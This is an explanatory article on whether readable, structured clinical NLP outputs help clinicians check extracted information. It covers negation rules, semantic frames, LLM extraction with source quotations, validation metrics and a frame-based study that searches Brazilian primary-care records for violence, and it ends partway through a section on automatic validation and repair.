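# Interpretable structured NLP outputs and whether they help clinicians validate them

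## What the software returns and what it means to check it

Clinical natural language processing (clinical NLP) uses software to extract information from medical text, such as clinic notes, radiology reports and discharge summaries. Family history and details of symptoms often appear only in such text, where a database query cannot find them. Some programs return structured output, meaning findings in named fields with defined values. Others return prose, a yes-or-no label or a number.

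Many researchers argue that structured, readable output lets health professionals check the software's work and correct its mistakes. Whether it does matters because clinicians have to answer for output they did not produce. In *AI Safety Scenario* (2025), the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care holds clinicians responsible for AI-written summaries and expects them to look for invented content and missing information. McDonald (2026), writing for a medical defence organisation in *Lost in ‘transcription’*, likewise advises doctors that consultation notes drafted by an AI scribe count as their own. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One of its four conditions is that a professional can "independently review the basis" for each recommendation.

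All of this assumes that clinicians can and will check the output. A commentary in Medical Economics (2026) reports that physicians change a median of 9% of the words in an AI-drafted note and sign nearly one note in seven without editing it. Those figures don't measure how carefully physicians read the notes, since a correct draft needs no editing.

### One note, five outputs

An invented note reads, "Mother had breast cancer at 52. Patient denies a lump in the left breast." Five kinds of software might return the following for it.

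| Form | Output for the note |
|---|---|
| Rule match | Breast cancer: not negated, recent, person other than the patient (trigger "Mother"). Lump: negated (trigger "denies"), recent, patient. |
| Semantic frame | Term: cancer. Modifier: breast. Experiencer: mother. Negation: none. Also the report number, the section and the full sentence. |
| Language model's fields | Breast cancer: family, mother, past; quotation "Mother had breast cancer at 52". Lump, left breast: patient, denied; quotation "Patient denies a lump in the left breast". |
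| Free-text summary | "Family history of breast cancer (mother, 52). No breast lump." |
| Risk score | 0.17 |

The rule match follows ConText, a widely used set of rules. *ContextD*, a paper on its Dutch version, describes them in detail. Another program first marks the medical conditions in the text. ConText then gives each condition three default values (not negated, recent, belonging to the patient) and changes a default only if the condition falls within the reach of a trigger word. The reach of "Mother" runs to the end of its sentence, so ConText assigns the cancer to someone other than the patient. A word such as "but" can end the reach earlier. *Negation detection in Dutch clinical texts* gives the example "No signs of infection, but pneumonia persists", where the negation has to stop before the pneumonia. The invented note has no trigger word that changes the time value, so the mother's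 cancer stays "recent", although the note doesn't show when she was 52. The program found no evidence for "recent", but the screen displays it in the same way as values that are based on evidence.

A semantic frame describes a type of situation with named roles, and particular words evoke it. FrameNet, a database of frames for general English, has one for medical conditions, and PreMOn's *Medical_conditions* page lists its roles, including the patient, the body part and the cause. The frame in the table is more specialised. *Automated ancillary cancer history classification for mesothelioma patients from free-text clinical reports* (Wilson, Chapman and colleagues, 2010) describes a program that fills seven slots for each mention of cancer. On the invented note, it would stop at "cancer", search up to five words back and find "breast", then search before "breast cancer" for a negation phrase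 and find none. It would attribute the cancer to the patient by default, but the word "mother" would override that. The frame has no slot for age. The program's word list does not contain "lump", so the second sentence would produce no frame. That is reasonable in a program for cancer history, but a reader who saw only the frame would not know that the note had a second sentence.

The language model output in the table borrows from two recent systems. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues, 2026) converted 300,720 discharge summaries from MIMIC, a public hospital dataset, into tables. Its model works from a schema, a fixed list of fields and permitted values, that assigns each item of medical history to either the patient or the family. *VERGE* (Hooman, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) extracted signs of colorectal cancer. Its fields include whether the finding is affirmed or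 denied in the note and a passage from the note as evidence.

The summary is the easiest of the five to read, but it misstates the note. The note says the patient denied a lump in the left breast, while the summary states as fact that there is no lump in either breast. *CliniCIRCA* (2026), on building timelines from mental health records, found similar errors in a language model's extractions. Roughly half of the errors of meaning either made an uncertain statement sound more certain or added detail that wasn't in the note, such as "twice daily".

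As for the score, 0.17 might rest on the mother's cancer, on the mention of a lump, or on a misreading of both.

### Three things that people call interpretable

Researchers use "interpretable" to mean that the output is readable, that the process behind it is readable, or that the output has a source link, which points from an extracted value to the passage offered as its evidence. Wilson and colleagues' frame has all three features, because its slots hold ordinary words, people wrote its rules, and it stores the source sentence. The three need not occur together, although systems like this one can make it seem that they do.

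A readable output need not come from a model whose reasoning people can follow. *Design considerations for a hierarchical semantic compositional framework* (Taira, Garlid and Speier, 2022) describes software that turns a sentence into a logical representation of its meaning, and treats explaining how the software derived its answers as an additional, stricter requirement. The design allows rules, statistics or deep learning to produce the representation, so an opaque model can return "breast cancer, mother, past", and any nurse can read it. But without a quotation from the record, the nurse has to go back through the record to check it. *EviSearch* (2026) makes the same point about data from published trials, where a reviewer who gets a value without a source has to read the paper again.

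A readable process can also produce an unreadable output. Suppose a hospital writes a rule giving two points for a mother with breast cancer and three for a lump, and the program prints only the total. Anyone can follow the rule, but a clinician learns very little from a "2" in the chart. Sometimes an output is hard to read only because of how it is displayed. To save money, Schwethelm and colleagues had their model output single letters for some fields, such as F for family, and a later step turned the letters back into words for human reviewers.

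Finally, a program could print 0.17 and highlight the first sentence of the note. The clinician would know where to look, but not whether the model had wrongly attributed the cancer to the patient.

None of the three guarantees a correct answer. Schwethelm and colleagues left their rule-based extractions out of the doctors' review, reasoning that such rules are deterministic and auditable. But a rule that misreads a phrase will misread it every time, and an auditable rule may not have been audited. Their comparison of the rules' results with MIMIC's existing tables is more reassuring. The patient's recorded gender matched in 99.96% of cases and the hospital service at discharge in 99.16%.

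A source link can quote the note accurately without supporting the claim it is attached to. In VERGE, a checking stage sent 367 of 4,033 claims back for correction. It flagged 222 of them because the text did not clinically support the claim, and raised 67 flags for weak, missing or untraceable evidence. In one case the model had answered "yes" to abdominal pain and accurately quoted a sentence about rectal bleeding. The same language model extracted the claims and made these clinical judgements, so the counts are only as reliable as that model. Still, the gap between the two kinds of flag is wide enough to show that matching a quotation to the note is a small part of checking it.

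A quotation may also be too short. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which tested answers to questions about clinical guidelines, found that some models failed to copy the source word for word, while others copied it exactly but left out context a reader would need. For example, "breast cancer at 52" is an exact quotation from the invented note, but it omits who had the cancer.

### Checking an item and validating a system

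A clinician who compares "breast cancer, mother" with the note and accepts it has made an item check, which is a judgement on one value for one patient. System validation measures how often a program is right over a sample with known answers. Advocates of readable output often say "validate" for both, but the two require different work, and success at one is little evidence of success at the other. A physician may catch every error in today's chart without learning the program's error rate, and errors in individual charts can still go unnoticed at a hospital that has measured that rate.

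Schwethelm and colleagues had three doctors compare extracted items with the source text. The doctors checked 171 cases for each section of the discharge summary that a language model had helped to process. They made 13,744 judgements but corrected nothing, because the aim was to measure accuracy. For past medical history, 95.2% of items were right, but only 72.8% of cases had a list with no wrong or missing items. A researcher counting diabetics across a hospital can use the item-level figure, but the case-level figure matters at the bedside, where a clinician sees a patient's history as a list of about a dozen items and more than one list in four contains a mistake.

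A validation result also describes only the sample it was measured on. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for research on medical summaries, cites a review of 30 studies. The researchers tested their software on their own data in all 30, but on data from elsewhere in only two. The known answers can be wrong too. Wilson and colleagues took the majority view of three annotators as correct, but in one report two of them overlooked "TCC", an abbreviation for a type of cancer.

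Correcting a record is likewise different from correcting the system. If the program assigns the mother's cancer to the patient, a nurse can fix that record by changing the field, but the program will make the same mistake in the next note. Preventing that means changing whatever produced the error. Wilson and colleagues traced several errors to the phrase "tumor debulking", the name of an operation, which their program took for a mention of a tumour. Adding the missing word to the program's list would stop it from making that error in later reports. An opaque model may have no such list to edit.

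Validation studies mostly report precision, recall and F1. Precision is the share of the program's findings that are right, and recall is the share of the true findings that it returns. Suppose 20 out of 100 notes record a family history of breast cancer, and a program flags 18 notes, 15 of them correctly. It has flagged 3 notes wrongly and missed 5 of the 20.

- Precision = 15 / (15 + 3) = 83%
- Recall = 15 / (15 + 5) = 75%
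- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 79%

F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two, so it is closer to the lower one than an ordinary average would be. Authors calculate "accuracy" in different ways. Wilson and colleagues divided all correct answers by all reports, which gives this program 92% because it includes the 77 notes the program correctly left unflagged. By that measure, a program that never flagged anything would score 80%. Schwethelm and colleagues gave no credit for leaving things out, on the ground that "correctly not extracted" means nothing when the task is to extract everything. They divided correct findings by the sum of correct findings, false alarms and misses, which gives 65% for the program that scored 92% by the first method.

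Systems with the same F1 can make different errors, and the difference can matter to patients. Hooman and colleagues compared several systems on the same notes, and two had an F1 of 0.711. One, a rule-based program, had a precision of 0.846 and a recall of 0.613. The other, a language model given only the note, had a precision of 0.706 and a recall of 0.715. The rule-based program missed about 270 of the 702 true findings and raised about 80 false alarms, while the model missed about 200 and raised about 210. Which is better depends on whether a missed symptom or a needless referral does more harm.

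False alarms are also easier for a reviewer to find than missed notes. In the example, a reviewer can find all three false alarms by checking the 18 flagged notes, but finding the five missed notes means searching the 82 that the program did not flag.

### Four kinds of error

Software can go wrong on the invented note in at least four ways.

A **wrong value** puts incorrect content in the right field: "mother, breast cancer at 25".

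A **wrong attachment** links the right words to the wrong person or the wrong side of the body, or misreads a negation. For example, the software might record the mother's cancer as the patient's, place a left-breast lump in the right breast, or list a lump that the patient denied having. *CuraView* (2026), a system for detecting errors in medical text, treats reversed negation as a separate category because losing a single "no" can change the assessment of a patient's risk.

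An **invented value** has no basis in the note, as in "mother, stage II breast cancer".

An **omission** is a fact in the note that is missing from the output. The frame in the table omits the age of 52 and the lump.

These types of error are sometimes hard to tell apart. Suppose the output reads "mother, cancer of the left breast". The word "left" appears elsewhere in the note, so this looks like a wrong attachment, but the note gives no side for the mother's cancer. *CliniCIRCA* classifies an error as one of meaning if the source states the attribute and the software changes it, and as an invention if the source gives no such attribute. By that rule the mother's "left" is an invention. Anyone comparing error counts between studies first has to find out how each study classified such cases.

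Doctors in the study by Schwethelm and colleagues recorded 231 omissions, 157 incorrect attributes, 42 items with a clinically altered meaning and 14 fabrications. (An error that two doctors noticed counts twice.) In one case, the software omitted sliding-scale insulin, which was plainly listed among a patient's medications. It also recorded a single dose of furosemide, a diuretic, as a daily one, and described "stents" as coronary stents when the note never gave their location. Omissions were also more common than fabrications in free text, but the gap was smaller. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises work by Asgari and colleagues, who examined 12,999 sentences from AI-written clinical notes and found a rate of 1.47% for invented content and 3.45% for omissions.

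Clinicians seem to worry more about invented content than about omissions, though omissions are harder to check. *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor* (Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues, 2026) mentions an unfinished interview study in which all eight clinicians so far had raised invented content as a concern. None had thought seriously about omissions until the interviewer brought them up. The sample is small, but the paper's argument does not depend on it. Source links let a reader check what the software included, but not what it left out. To find every omission, the reader would have to read the whole record, which is the work the software was supposed to save.

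### Who does the checking

"Clinician" here covers several groups. The treating physician signs the note. Nurses review records for care and for quality programmes, and coders turn them into billing categories. Research coordinators fill in trial and registry forms, while surveillance staff look for infections or other reportable events. These groups differ in what they know and how much time they have for the task, so a result for one may not hold for another. A physician may remember that the patient's mother is alive and well, while a coder who has never met the patient may know the definition of each field far better. Wilson and colleagues noted that the choice between physicians, coders and nurses can affect both the accuracy and the cost of data taken from records by hand.

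People and models also tend to make different mistakes when filling in the same form. *Who Fails Where?* (2026) compared a model with a human extractor on ultrasound reports for endometriosis. The model did best on dates and numbers and worse on categories and free text, where it left things out or used inconsistent terms. The human extractor rarely misunderstood the medicine. A typical human error was reading a three-dimensional measurement correctly but failing to split it across the three fields the database required.

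Even within one profession, reviewers differ in what they will approve. In Schwethelm and colleagues' study, doctors marked 992 judgements as ambiguous, and 939 of those concerned medication lists. Many of the source notes didn't give a drug's strength, and when it was missing, one doctor routinely marked the extraction as ambiguous while the others approved it.

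## The case for frames and rules

Semantic frames began in linguistics as an account of how people understand words. Fillmore (1982) set out the research programme in *Frame Semantics*. Petruck's *Frame semantics* defines a frame as a system of concepts that a person has to grasp as a whole to understand any one of them. For instance, nobody can know what "sell" means without knowing about buyers, goods and money.

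Writing a sentence out as a frame also shows what information is missing. *A frame semantic overview of NLP-based information extraction for cancer-related EHR notes* (Datta, Bernstam and Roberts, 2019) gives the example "Jerry sold a car to Chuck", which supplies a seller, a buyer and goods but leaves the money role empty. In a medical record, an empty role could prompt a useful question. If the frame for an injury lists no cause, for example, a nurse may want to ask how it happened.

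Each frame in FrameNet has a definition, a set of roles called frame elements, and links to other frames. Dutra, Lorenzi and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Frame Semantic Patterns for Identifying Underreporting of Notifiable Events in Healthcare* with the frame for suffering an injury. Their group, FrameNet Brasil, builds a Portuguese counterpart to the English database.

| Part of the frame | Content for Experience_bodily_harm |
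|---|---|
| Definition | A person suffers an injury to a part of the body |
| Core elements | Experiencer (the injured person), Body_part |
| Peripheral elements | Injuring_entity (the thing that caused the injury), Severity |
| Links | A more specific kind of Undergoing; Cause_harm presupposes it |
| Words | injury, break, bruise |

The main argument for structured output is that clinicians can check it against the text one role at a time. Given the invented sentence "Patient bruised her arm on a door", a program would return the patient as Experiencer, the arm as Body_part and the door as Injuring_entity. A clinician can answer yes or no from the text to whether the patient was hurt, whether the injury was to her arm and whether the note mentions a door, whereas a risk score of 0.17 gives the clinician nothing to look up.

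### Rules that a reader can apply by hand

Clinical software used readable rules long before anyone applied frames to Brazilian medical records. *A Simple Algorithm for Identifying Negated Findings and Diseases in Discharge Summaries* (Chapman, Bridewell and colleagues, 2001) introduced NegEx, which identifies conditions recorded as absent in a patient's notes. It consists of 35 phrases and a few regular expressions (text search patterns). NegEx treats a condition as negated if at most five words or medical terms separate it from a phrase such as "no" or "without". It ignores phrases that only look like negations, such as "not ruled out".

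Anyone can apply the NegEx rule by hand. Chapman and colleagues give this example: "The chest X-ray showed no infiltrates and EKG revealed sinus tachycardia." Only four words separate "no" from "sinus tachycardia", a fast heart rhythm, so the rule, applied literally, would negate the tachycardia as well as the infiltrates. A reader can predict that error without running the program, and can also see that making "and" end the negation would fix it but cause the program to misread "no cyanosis and edema". *ConText* (Chapman, Chu and Dowling, 2007) later extended NegEx, partly by adding words such as "but" that end a negation early.

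To test NegEx, three physicians read 1,000 sentences from intensive-care discharge summaries and marked 1,235 findings and diseases as present, absent or ambiguous. NegEx had a precision of 84.5% and a recall of 77.8% at identifying the absent ones. A cruder rule, which negated everything from a negating word or phrase to the end of the sentence, had higher recall (88.3%) but lower precision (68.4%).

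Because NegEx is a list of phrases, its developers could score each one separately. Three phrases, "no", "without" and "no evidence of", produced 82% of the correct negations. "Not" was right 58% of the time, and "versus" was never right. When the program missed denials of bleeding and seizures, the developers traced most of the misses to "no further" and similar phrases, which they had put on the wrong list. This diagnosis would be hard to make for an opaque model, but the people who made it had written the program. The physicians' task was to supply the right answers from the text, not to review the program's output or rules.

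Readable rules can be less accurate than neural models. *Negation detection in Dutch clinical texts* compared ConText-style rules with a neural language model on 12,419 medical terms. The rules reached an F1 of 0.857 and the neural model 0.944. The gap was small for radiology reports, which are the most regular in form (0.932 against 0.961), and wider for general practitioners' notes (0.732 against 0.931). The rules' mistakes had recognisable causes. Of 331 false positives, 136 arose because the rules extended a negation too far along the sentence, and 119 because the negation belonged to another term, as in "no further investigation of weight loss". The researchers suggest that showing users the applied rule might lead hospitals to adopt such a system faster, but they did not test this with users.

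Frames extend the same approach from single properties, such as negation, to whole descriptions. Datta and colleagues found 79 publications on extracting details about cancer from medical records and expressed the details from all of them as frames, although developers in the field rarely use the term. The most common frame, cancer diagnosis, applied to 36 of the publications. The review excluded programs that only sort whole documents into categories, because a category has no roles to fill.

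Roberts, Si and colleagues argue in *A FrameNet for Cancer Information in Clinical Narratives* that many such programs mix up finding information with deciding what it means. One study may need patients with a lung tumour of at least 2 cm, while another may need patients with two tumours of 1 cm each. A program that records every tumour and its size can serve both, with a short rule for each study. If a patient wrongly qualifies for a study, this separation should also help a reviewer see whether the program recorded the wrong size or the study's rule was badly written.

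Their pilot project also showed that annotators often disagree about some roles. Two people labelled each of nearly 8,000 sentences, and their agreement, measured as an F1 score, was 0.88 for whether surgeons could remove a tumour and 0.84 for family history, but 0.41 for quantities and 0.33 for complications. The researchers attribute the low scores to the rarity of those roles, which gave the annotators little practice. Whatever the reason, a clinician can't settle whether "complication" has the right value if trained people disagree about what belongs there.

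### Rudin's argument for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes the best-known general argument for software that people can follow. Rudin wants developers to build interpretable models from the start when the stakes are high, rather than follow the common practice of building an opaque model and then adding an explanation. *Medical Heuristic Learning* (2026), which describes a way to write readable clinical rules with language models, warns that explanations added after an opaque model has produced its output do not show how the model reached it. A clinician might therefore approve a sensible explanation that has little to do with why the model gave its answer.

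*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), a tutorial Rudin co-wrote, goes further and doubts that any high-stakes decision needs an opaque model. It also criticizes most practitioners for never trying to build a readable one. This argument is partly empirical, since it assumes that, with effort, a readable model can be nearly as accurate as an opaque one.

Some recent evidence fits that assumption. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.917 for an opaque model and 0.900 for a readable one that adds up a separate curve for each variable. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The paper nevertheless favours the opaque model with explanations, because the explanations conveyed nearly as much as the readable model did.

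*Stop comparing spells*, a defence of readable models in medicine, considers a harder hypothetical case, in which a model with five familiar variables detects 75% of imminent cardiac arrests and an opaque model with hundreds of variables detects 85%. The article first argues that such gaps often reflect too little investment in the readable model. That is a good reason to invest, but it doesn't settle which model a hospital should use in the meantime.

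Readable models may also be harder to understand than they look. *No silver bullet* accepts that a person can find a correct explanation for a prediction by inspecting a model such as a decision tree, but the explanation may include many conditions that didn't affect the result, so the reader can't tell which ones mattered.

Rudin's argument concerns models that make predictions, but it also applies to software that reads notes. NegEx would meet Rudin's standard because people can follow every step from the sentence to the answer, whereas a neural network that fills in a form would not, even if the form is tidy. FrameNet Brasil's work on violence combines the two approaches by putting readable search patterns on top of a neural network.

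### Searching Recife's records for violence

Health professionals in Brazil have to notify the authorities when they identify violence against women, but many cases go unreported. Staff are overworked, some fear retaliation, and others don't recognise that an injury came from violence. Dutra and colleagues looked for such cases in the free text of 3.8 million primary care records from Recife, a large city in the north-east. They split the records into 21 million sentences.

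The team first had to extend FrameNet, which had few frames for medicine. Dutra, Lorenzi and colleagues describe the start of that work in *Building a Frame-Semantic Model of the Healthcare Domain*. They used patients' complaints from another city, São Caetano do Sul. Two of them were from that city's health department, so the project had some contact with the health service from early on. By the time of the Recife study, the team had 35 frames for healthcare and 48 for violence, with more than 4,500 words and expressions attached.

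Seven annotators then labelled 2,352 sentences by hand. The team added these to more than 130,000 older annotations and retrained a neural parser, a program that assigns frames and roles to new sentences. The parser labelled all 21 million sentences in about 62 hours on a single graphics processor.

Finally, the team wrote patterns to search the parser's labels. Their example, translated from Portuguese, is "Patient reports that husband hits her when he gets angry". It becomes a match as follows.

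1. A preparatory program splits the sentence into words and reduces each to its dictionary form, so that *bate* ("hits") becomes *bater* ("hit").
2. The parser recognises that "hits" evokes the frame Cause_harm, whose core elements are an Agent and a Victim.
3. It assigns "husband" to the Agent. The Victim is the patient, whom the sentence calls "her".
4. The word "husband" evokes a frame of its own, Personal_relationship.
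5. The pattern requires a Cause_harm frame in which the Agent is a word that evokes Personal_relationship. The sentence qualifies, and the program returns it as physical violence by a family member or a person related to the victim.

A health worker who had never heard of frame semantics could follow these steps, and might also notice that the pattern, as the paper describes it, puts no condition on the Victim. It would also match "Patient reports that husband hits their son". The matches that reviewers rejected as inexact for this pattern included 75 reports of violence that the patient had witnessed and 42 in which the patient was the aggressor. A condition on the Victim might have excluded many of them. Nobody could find a gap like that by reading the weights of a neural network, and being able to spot it here is probably the best evidence in the study for readable patterns.

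The team drafted 19 patterns for eight kinds of violence and ran them over the whole collection. They dropped six that had fewer than 30 matches and five that returned too many false alarms. The remaining eight covered general violence, sexual violence and neglect, which left no patterns for psychological violence, child labour, or violence against Indigenous, disabled or LGBTQIA+ people.

Six annotators checked a sample of 5,000 matching sentences, or 4,186 without duplicates. In the first round, they accepted a match only if every part of the pattern was present and the patient was the victim. In the second, they checked whether each rejected match was still a report of gender-based violence that a surveillance team would want to see. The table gives the precision of each pattern by both standards.

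| Pattern | Exact pattern | Any report of violence |
|---|---|---|
| Violence by family member or related person | 0.888 | 0.936 |
| Abuse of child or older person | 0.844 | 0.862 |
| Sexual abuse | 0.800 | 0.885 |
| Abuse by family member or related person | 0.775 | 0.820 |
| Abandonment of child or older person | 0.773 | 0.798 |
| Sexual violence by family member or related person | 0.570 | 0.760 |
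| Injury by family member or related person | 0.560 | 0.675 |
| Physical violence by family member or related person | 0.362 | 0.579 |
| All eight | 0.600 | 0.726 |

The pattern from the worked example did worst by both standards. It produced 1,013 of the 1,782 errors in the first round, and without it the overall precision would have been 0.73 for the exact pattern and 0.81 for any report of violence. According to the paper, a pattern with more parts can go wrong in more places. The parser also used Cause_harm for verbs such as "curse" and "despise", which do not describe physical acts.

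The overall precision of 0.726 depends on a broad definition of a correct match. For the physical violence pattern, the second round reclassified 345 errors as correct, including the 42 aggressive patients and 25 cases of self-inflicted violence. Reversing those 67 changes would lower the overall precision only slightly, to 0.71. Either way, someone following up the matches would find no relevant violence in more than a quarter of them.

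Psychological violence was the largest group among those 345 sentences, with 110. The team had tried to capture it with patterns and failed. One pattern looked for the word "psychological" attached to a word for harm, but only one of the 110 sentences used the word that way. Another looked for threats by a relative or partner, but in about half of the 33 threats, the note recorded only what someone had said, and a reader had to infer the threat. A pattern for fear returned various fears unrelated to violence, and about a third of the 22 relevant cases contained no word for fear. Another 49 sentences described gaslighting, in wording so varied that the team found no common set of frames.

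A frame needs a word to evoke it. "Hit" evokes its frame reliably, but a partner can use almost any words to gaslight someone into doubting her own memory. Adding words to the database would help with some cases, but probably not with most gaslighting.

### "Even when the model errs"

Dutra and colleagues conclude that their approach suits healthcare because its outputs "can be easily understood and validated by professionals, even when the model errs". The claim combines four premises:

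1. The output is an explicit structure that people can read.
2. Health professionals understand that structure.
3. Someone who understands the output can tell whether it is right.
4. This remains true when the output is wrong.

The study supports the first of these for the search patterns, but not for the labels they search, which come from a neural network. A reader can see that the parser labeled "curse" as Cause_harm, but not why. The parser's micro-F1, which pools all its labels into one score, was 50.68 out of 100 when a label had to match the human annotation exactly. The original version had scored 56.34 on easier text.

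With a score of about 51, fewer than half the matches may be wrong, because a pattern uses only a few labels and a role that includes one extra word may do no harm. Missed labels are more serious, because the pattern needs all its parts to match. As a hypothetical example, if the parser found the right frame for "hits" 70% of the time and the right Agent 70% of the time, independently, the pattern would catch only 49% of the sentences it was meant for.

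The study didn't ask any health professionals whether they understood the output. The six judges were linguists on the research team who co-authored the paper and knew how the patterns worked. The team thanks four partners in Recife's health department for their collaboration, but the evaluation does not include a review by them or by any practising clinician. A nurse would probably understand "physical violence by family member", with "husband" as the Agent. It is less clear whether the same nurse would understand a pattern in which "psychological" evokes the Domain frame and a word for harm fills its Predicate element. A hospital could hide such details behind plain labels, but then the reviewer would no longer see why the sentence had matched.

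The third premise, that understanding the output lets a person judge it, has better support. The annotators reached a verdict on thousands of matches, and the pattern gave them a definite question to answer. But they answered it by reading the sentence, and they might have done just as well with only the sentence and the question "Does this report violence?" The study didn't test this. It also doesn't report how often two annotators agreed, so the reliability of the verdicts is unknown. Clinicians would normally have more than a single sentence to go on. "Husband hits her" could describe a current danger or something from a marriage that ended years ago, and the rest of the record might show which.

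When the model errs, this holds for some kinds of error but not others. The annotators could recognise false alarms, sort them into 18 types of violence and connect many of them to the parser's use of one frame. This supports the claim, at least for people who know frame semantics. The team also concluded from this that the parser needs more examples that restrict Cause_harm to physical acts.

Clinicians cannot validate the cases that the patterns miss, because those cases produce no output. The study did not measure recall, so nobody knows what share of the violence in the 21 million sentences the patterns found. This is a serious gap for a project that aims to find cases others have overlooked. The 110 reports of psychological violence were found only because a pattern for physical violence matched them by mistake.

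Measuring recall would have been laborious. If violence appears in, say, one sentence in a thousand, annotators would have to read 100,000 random sentences to find about 100 examples. An easier method would be to start from patients the authorities already knew were victims and check how many of their records the patterns flagged. That would miss unreported cases but give a first estimate.

### Frames as input to a classifier

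A second study from the same project, *Evaluating FrameNet-Based Semantic Modeling for Gender-Based Violence Detection in Clinical Records* (Dutra, Lorenzi and colleagues, 2026), did measure recall, though for a different kind of system. The researchers fed the parser's labels into a classifier that sorts records into violence and non-violence. They used a linear support vector machine, which gives each feature a weight and decides by the weighted sum. They chose it partly because it is comparatively easy to interpret.

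The main data were 801 records, including 167 labelled as violence. A record was labelled as violence if it had a diagnosis code for aggression or fell within two days of an official violence notification or a matching death record. The non-violence records had codes that make violence unlikely, such as COVID-19. Two specialists also reviewed 100 less certain records, from within 30 days of a notification, and judged only 17 to be violence.

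| Input to the classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames from free text | 0.756 | 0.838 | 0.772 |
| Frames plus selected form fields | 0.759 | 0.832 | 0.771 |
| Form fields only | 0.345 | 0.701 | 0.461 |

The third version is called the demographic model, although its fields include diagnosis codes and the clinic's location as well as age and race. The large difference between 0.772 and 0.461 shows that the free text contains information about violence that the form fields lack. It doesn't show that frames are a good way to extract that information, because the study had no version trained on the plain words of the notes, which might have done worse than the one with frames or just as well.

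The team's labelling method raises another doubt. Diagnosis codes helped to decide which records counted as violence, and the team also ran the parser over the written descriptions of those codes. If the descriptions were among the features, the classifier could have relied partly on information used to assign the labels. The demographic model also had access to diagnosis codes and still did badly, so this overlap is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

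The classifier is also harder to interpret than the search patterns. It began with 15,456 features, including frames, frame elements, individual words and combinations of elements. The team used principal component analysis to replace these with 2,000 components, each a weighted mixture of the original features. The components kept 94.8% of the variation in the data, but they have no names that a nurse would recognise. One component might combine a little "pregnancy" and a little "fear" with small amounts of thousands of other features.

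The team could trace the components back to the original features and rank those features by importance. Personal_relationship, Fear, Health_conditions and several features to do with medicines ranked near the top. But the team say in a footnote that they could not yet identify which class each feature favoured. "Medicines" may have counted as a sign of violence or of an ordinary appointment. A clinician shown it as the reason for an alert would not know whether it counted for or against the alert.

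This may be a gap in the analysis and not a limit of the method. Both the compression and the classifier are linear, so the weight of an original feature *j* can be written as

β*j* = Σ*k* *v*jk *w*k

where *v*jk is the share of feature *j* in component *k*, and *w*k is the classifier's weight for that component. The sign of β*j* should show which class the feature favours. Even then, a clinician would face thousands of small weights, where a search pattern offers one frame and one role.

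Readable features still helped the researchers see what the demographic model relied on, which an F1 score alone would not have shown. When they ranked the model's features, 19 of the top 35 concerned the location of the health unit, and race was also prominent. They concluded that the model was relying on weak and potentially misleading indicators and could reinforce stereotypes.

An earlier report on the project, *Leverage data linkage and frame-based textual analysis*, explains that the team chose frames over plain text largely for interpretability. It also describes human checks of a previous version of the classifier, which had made only four false alarms and missed one case on its test set. The team then tried the classifier on 136 records with no known link to violence. It flagged 74, while the human evaluators found signs of violence in only 4 of the 136. It also flagged 24 of another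 26 records, all from around the time of a violence notification, and the evaluators confirmed 12. Many of the false alarms in this smaller group were routine visits for infants and children, and the team suspected that the classifier had come to associate motherhood with violence.

That check revealed a problem that did not show up on the test set. The evaluators found the errors by reading the records, though readable feature names probably made the cause easier to guess. In the 2026 paper, Dutra and colleagues call the patterns they found exploratory and write that these still "require validation in collaboration with healthcare professionals".

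## The case that the model itself need not be interpretable

Rudin wants people to be able to follow every step from the data to the answer. Two rival positions hold that clinicians don't need this. One holds that clinicians need to see the evidence in the record, so an opaque model is acceptable if it links every value to its source. The other holds that clinicians should trust software when researchers have measured how often it is right, much as they trust a drug that has succeeded in trials.

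### Evidence from the record

The argument for source links is that they let clinicians check an output without understanding the model that produced it. If a program reports that a patient's mother had breast cancer, a nurse can read the note and decide whether it supports that. This works the same way if a phrase list or a neural network found the sentence. Reading the program's rules wouldn't settle the question, since even clear rules sometimes produce errors. Hospital consultants already check people's work this way, opening the chart when they doubt a junior doctor's summary rather than asking how the junior doctor reads.

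This works for extraction, though not for a risk score, because the answer is already in the text.

A system designed this way could process the invented note ("Mother had breast cancer at 52. Patient denies a lump in the left breast.") as follows.

1. The developer puts the schema into the model's instructions. It lists the fields (condition, person, status, age, quotation, note identifier) and the permitted values, such as "affirmed" or "denied" for status.
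2. The model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Constrained decoding blocks any token that would break the schema.
3. With each value, the model returns a quotation and the identifier of the note that contains it.
4. An ordinary program searches that note for the quotation and rejects the item if the exact words aren't there.
5. A deterministic validator, which always gives the same verdict on the same output, checks the other fields. It sends any errors back to the model for another attempt.
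6. The clinician sees each value next to its quotation and accepts or corrects it.

Constrained decoding works on the model's probabilities. The model gives each possible next token *t* a probability *p*(*t*). The software sets the blocked tokens to zero and rescales the others so that they add up to 1:

*p*′(*t*) = *p*(*t*) / Σ*s* *p*(*s*), where *s* runs over the permitted tokens

Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.6 to "mother", 0.2 to "maternal" and 0.2 to "patient" for the person field. "Maternal" is not in the schema, so it is excluded, and the other two rise to 0.75 and 0.25. The output is now certain to be a permitted value, but the odds of "mother" against "patient" are still three to one. A badly designed schema can also cause errors. If it had a field for the side of the cancer and permitted only "left" and "right", the model would have to invent a side for the mother's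 cancer. Adding "not stated" to the permitted values would fix that.

*MasonNLP at MEDIQA-SYNUR 2026* (Karim and Uzuner, 2026) describes a working system of this general kind, which extracts nursing observations from transcripts of nurses talking with patients. Its schema has 193 types of observation. The model returns only an identifier and a value for each observation, and ordinary code looks up the official name, so the model can't misname a field. The code also discards unknown identifiers and duplicates, and limits categories to their permitted values. The instructions tell the model to leave out anything the transcript doesn't support, but don't require supporting quotations.

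### What automatic repair can fix

Shen (2026), in *Closed-Loop Validation-Repair for Healthcare Interoperability*, measured how much a validator helps. Three small open models each received 320 short written cases from ten medical specialties and had to return diagnosis and procedure codes, drug frequencies, dosage units and a few other fields. The prompt already contained the schema and two examples of correct output.

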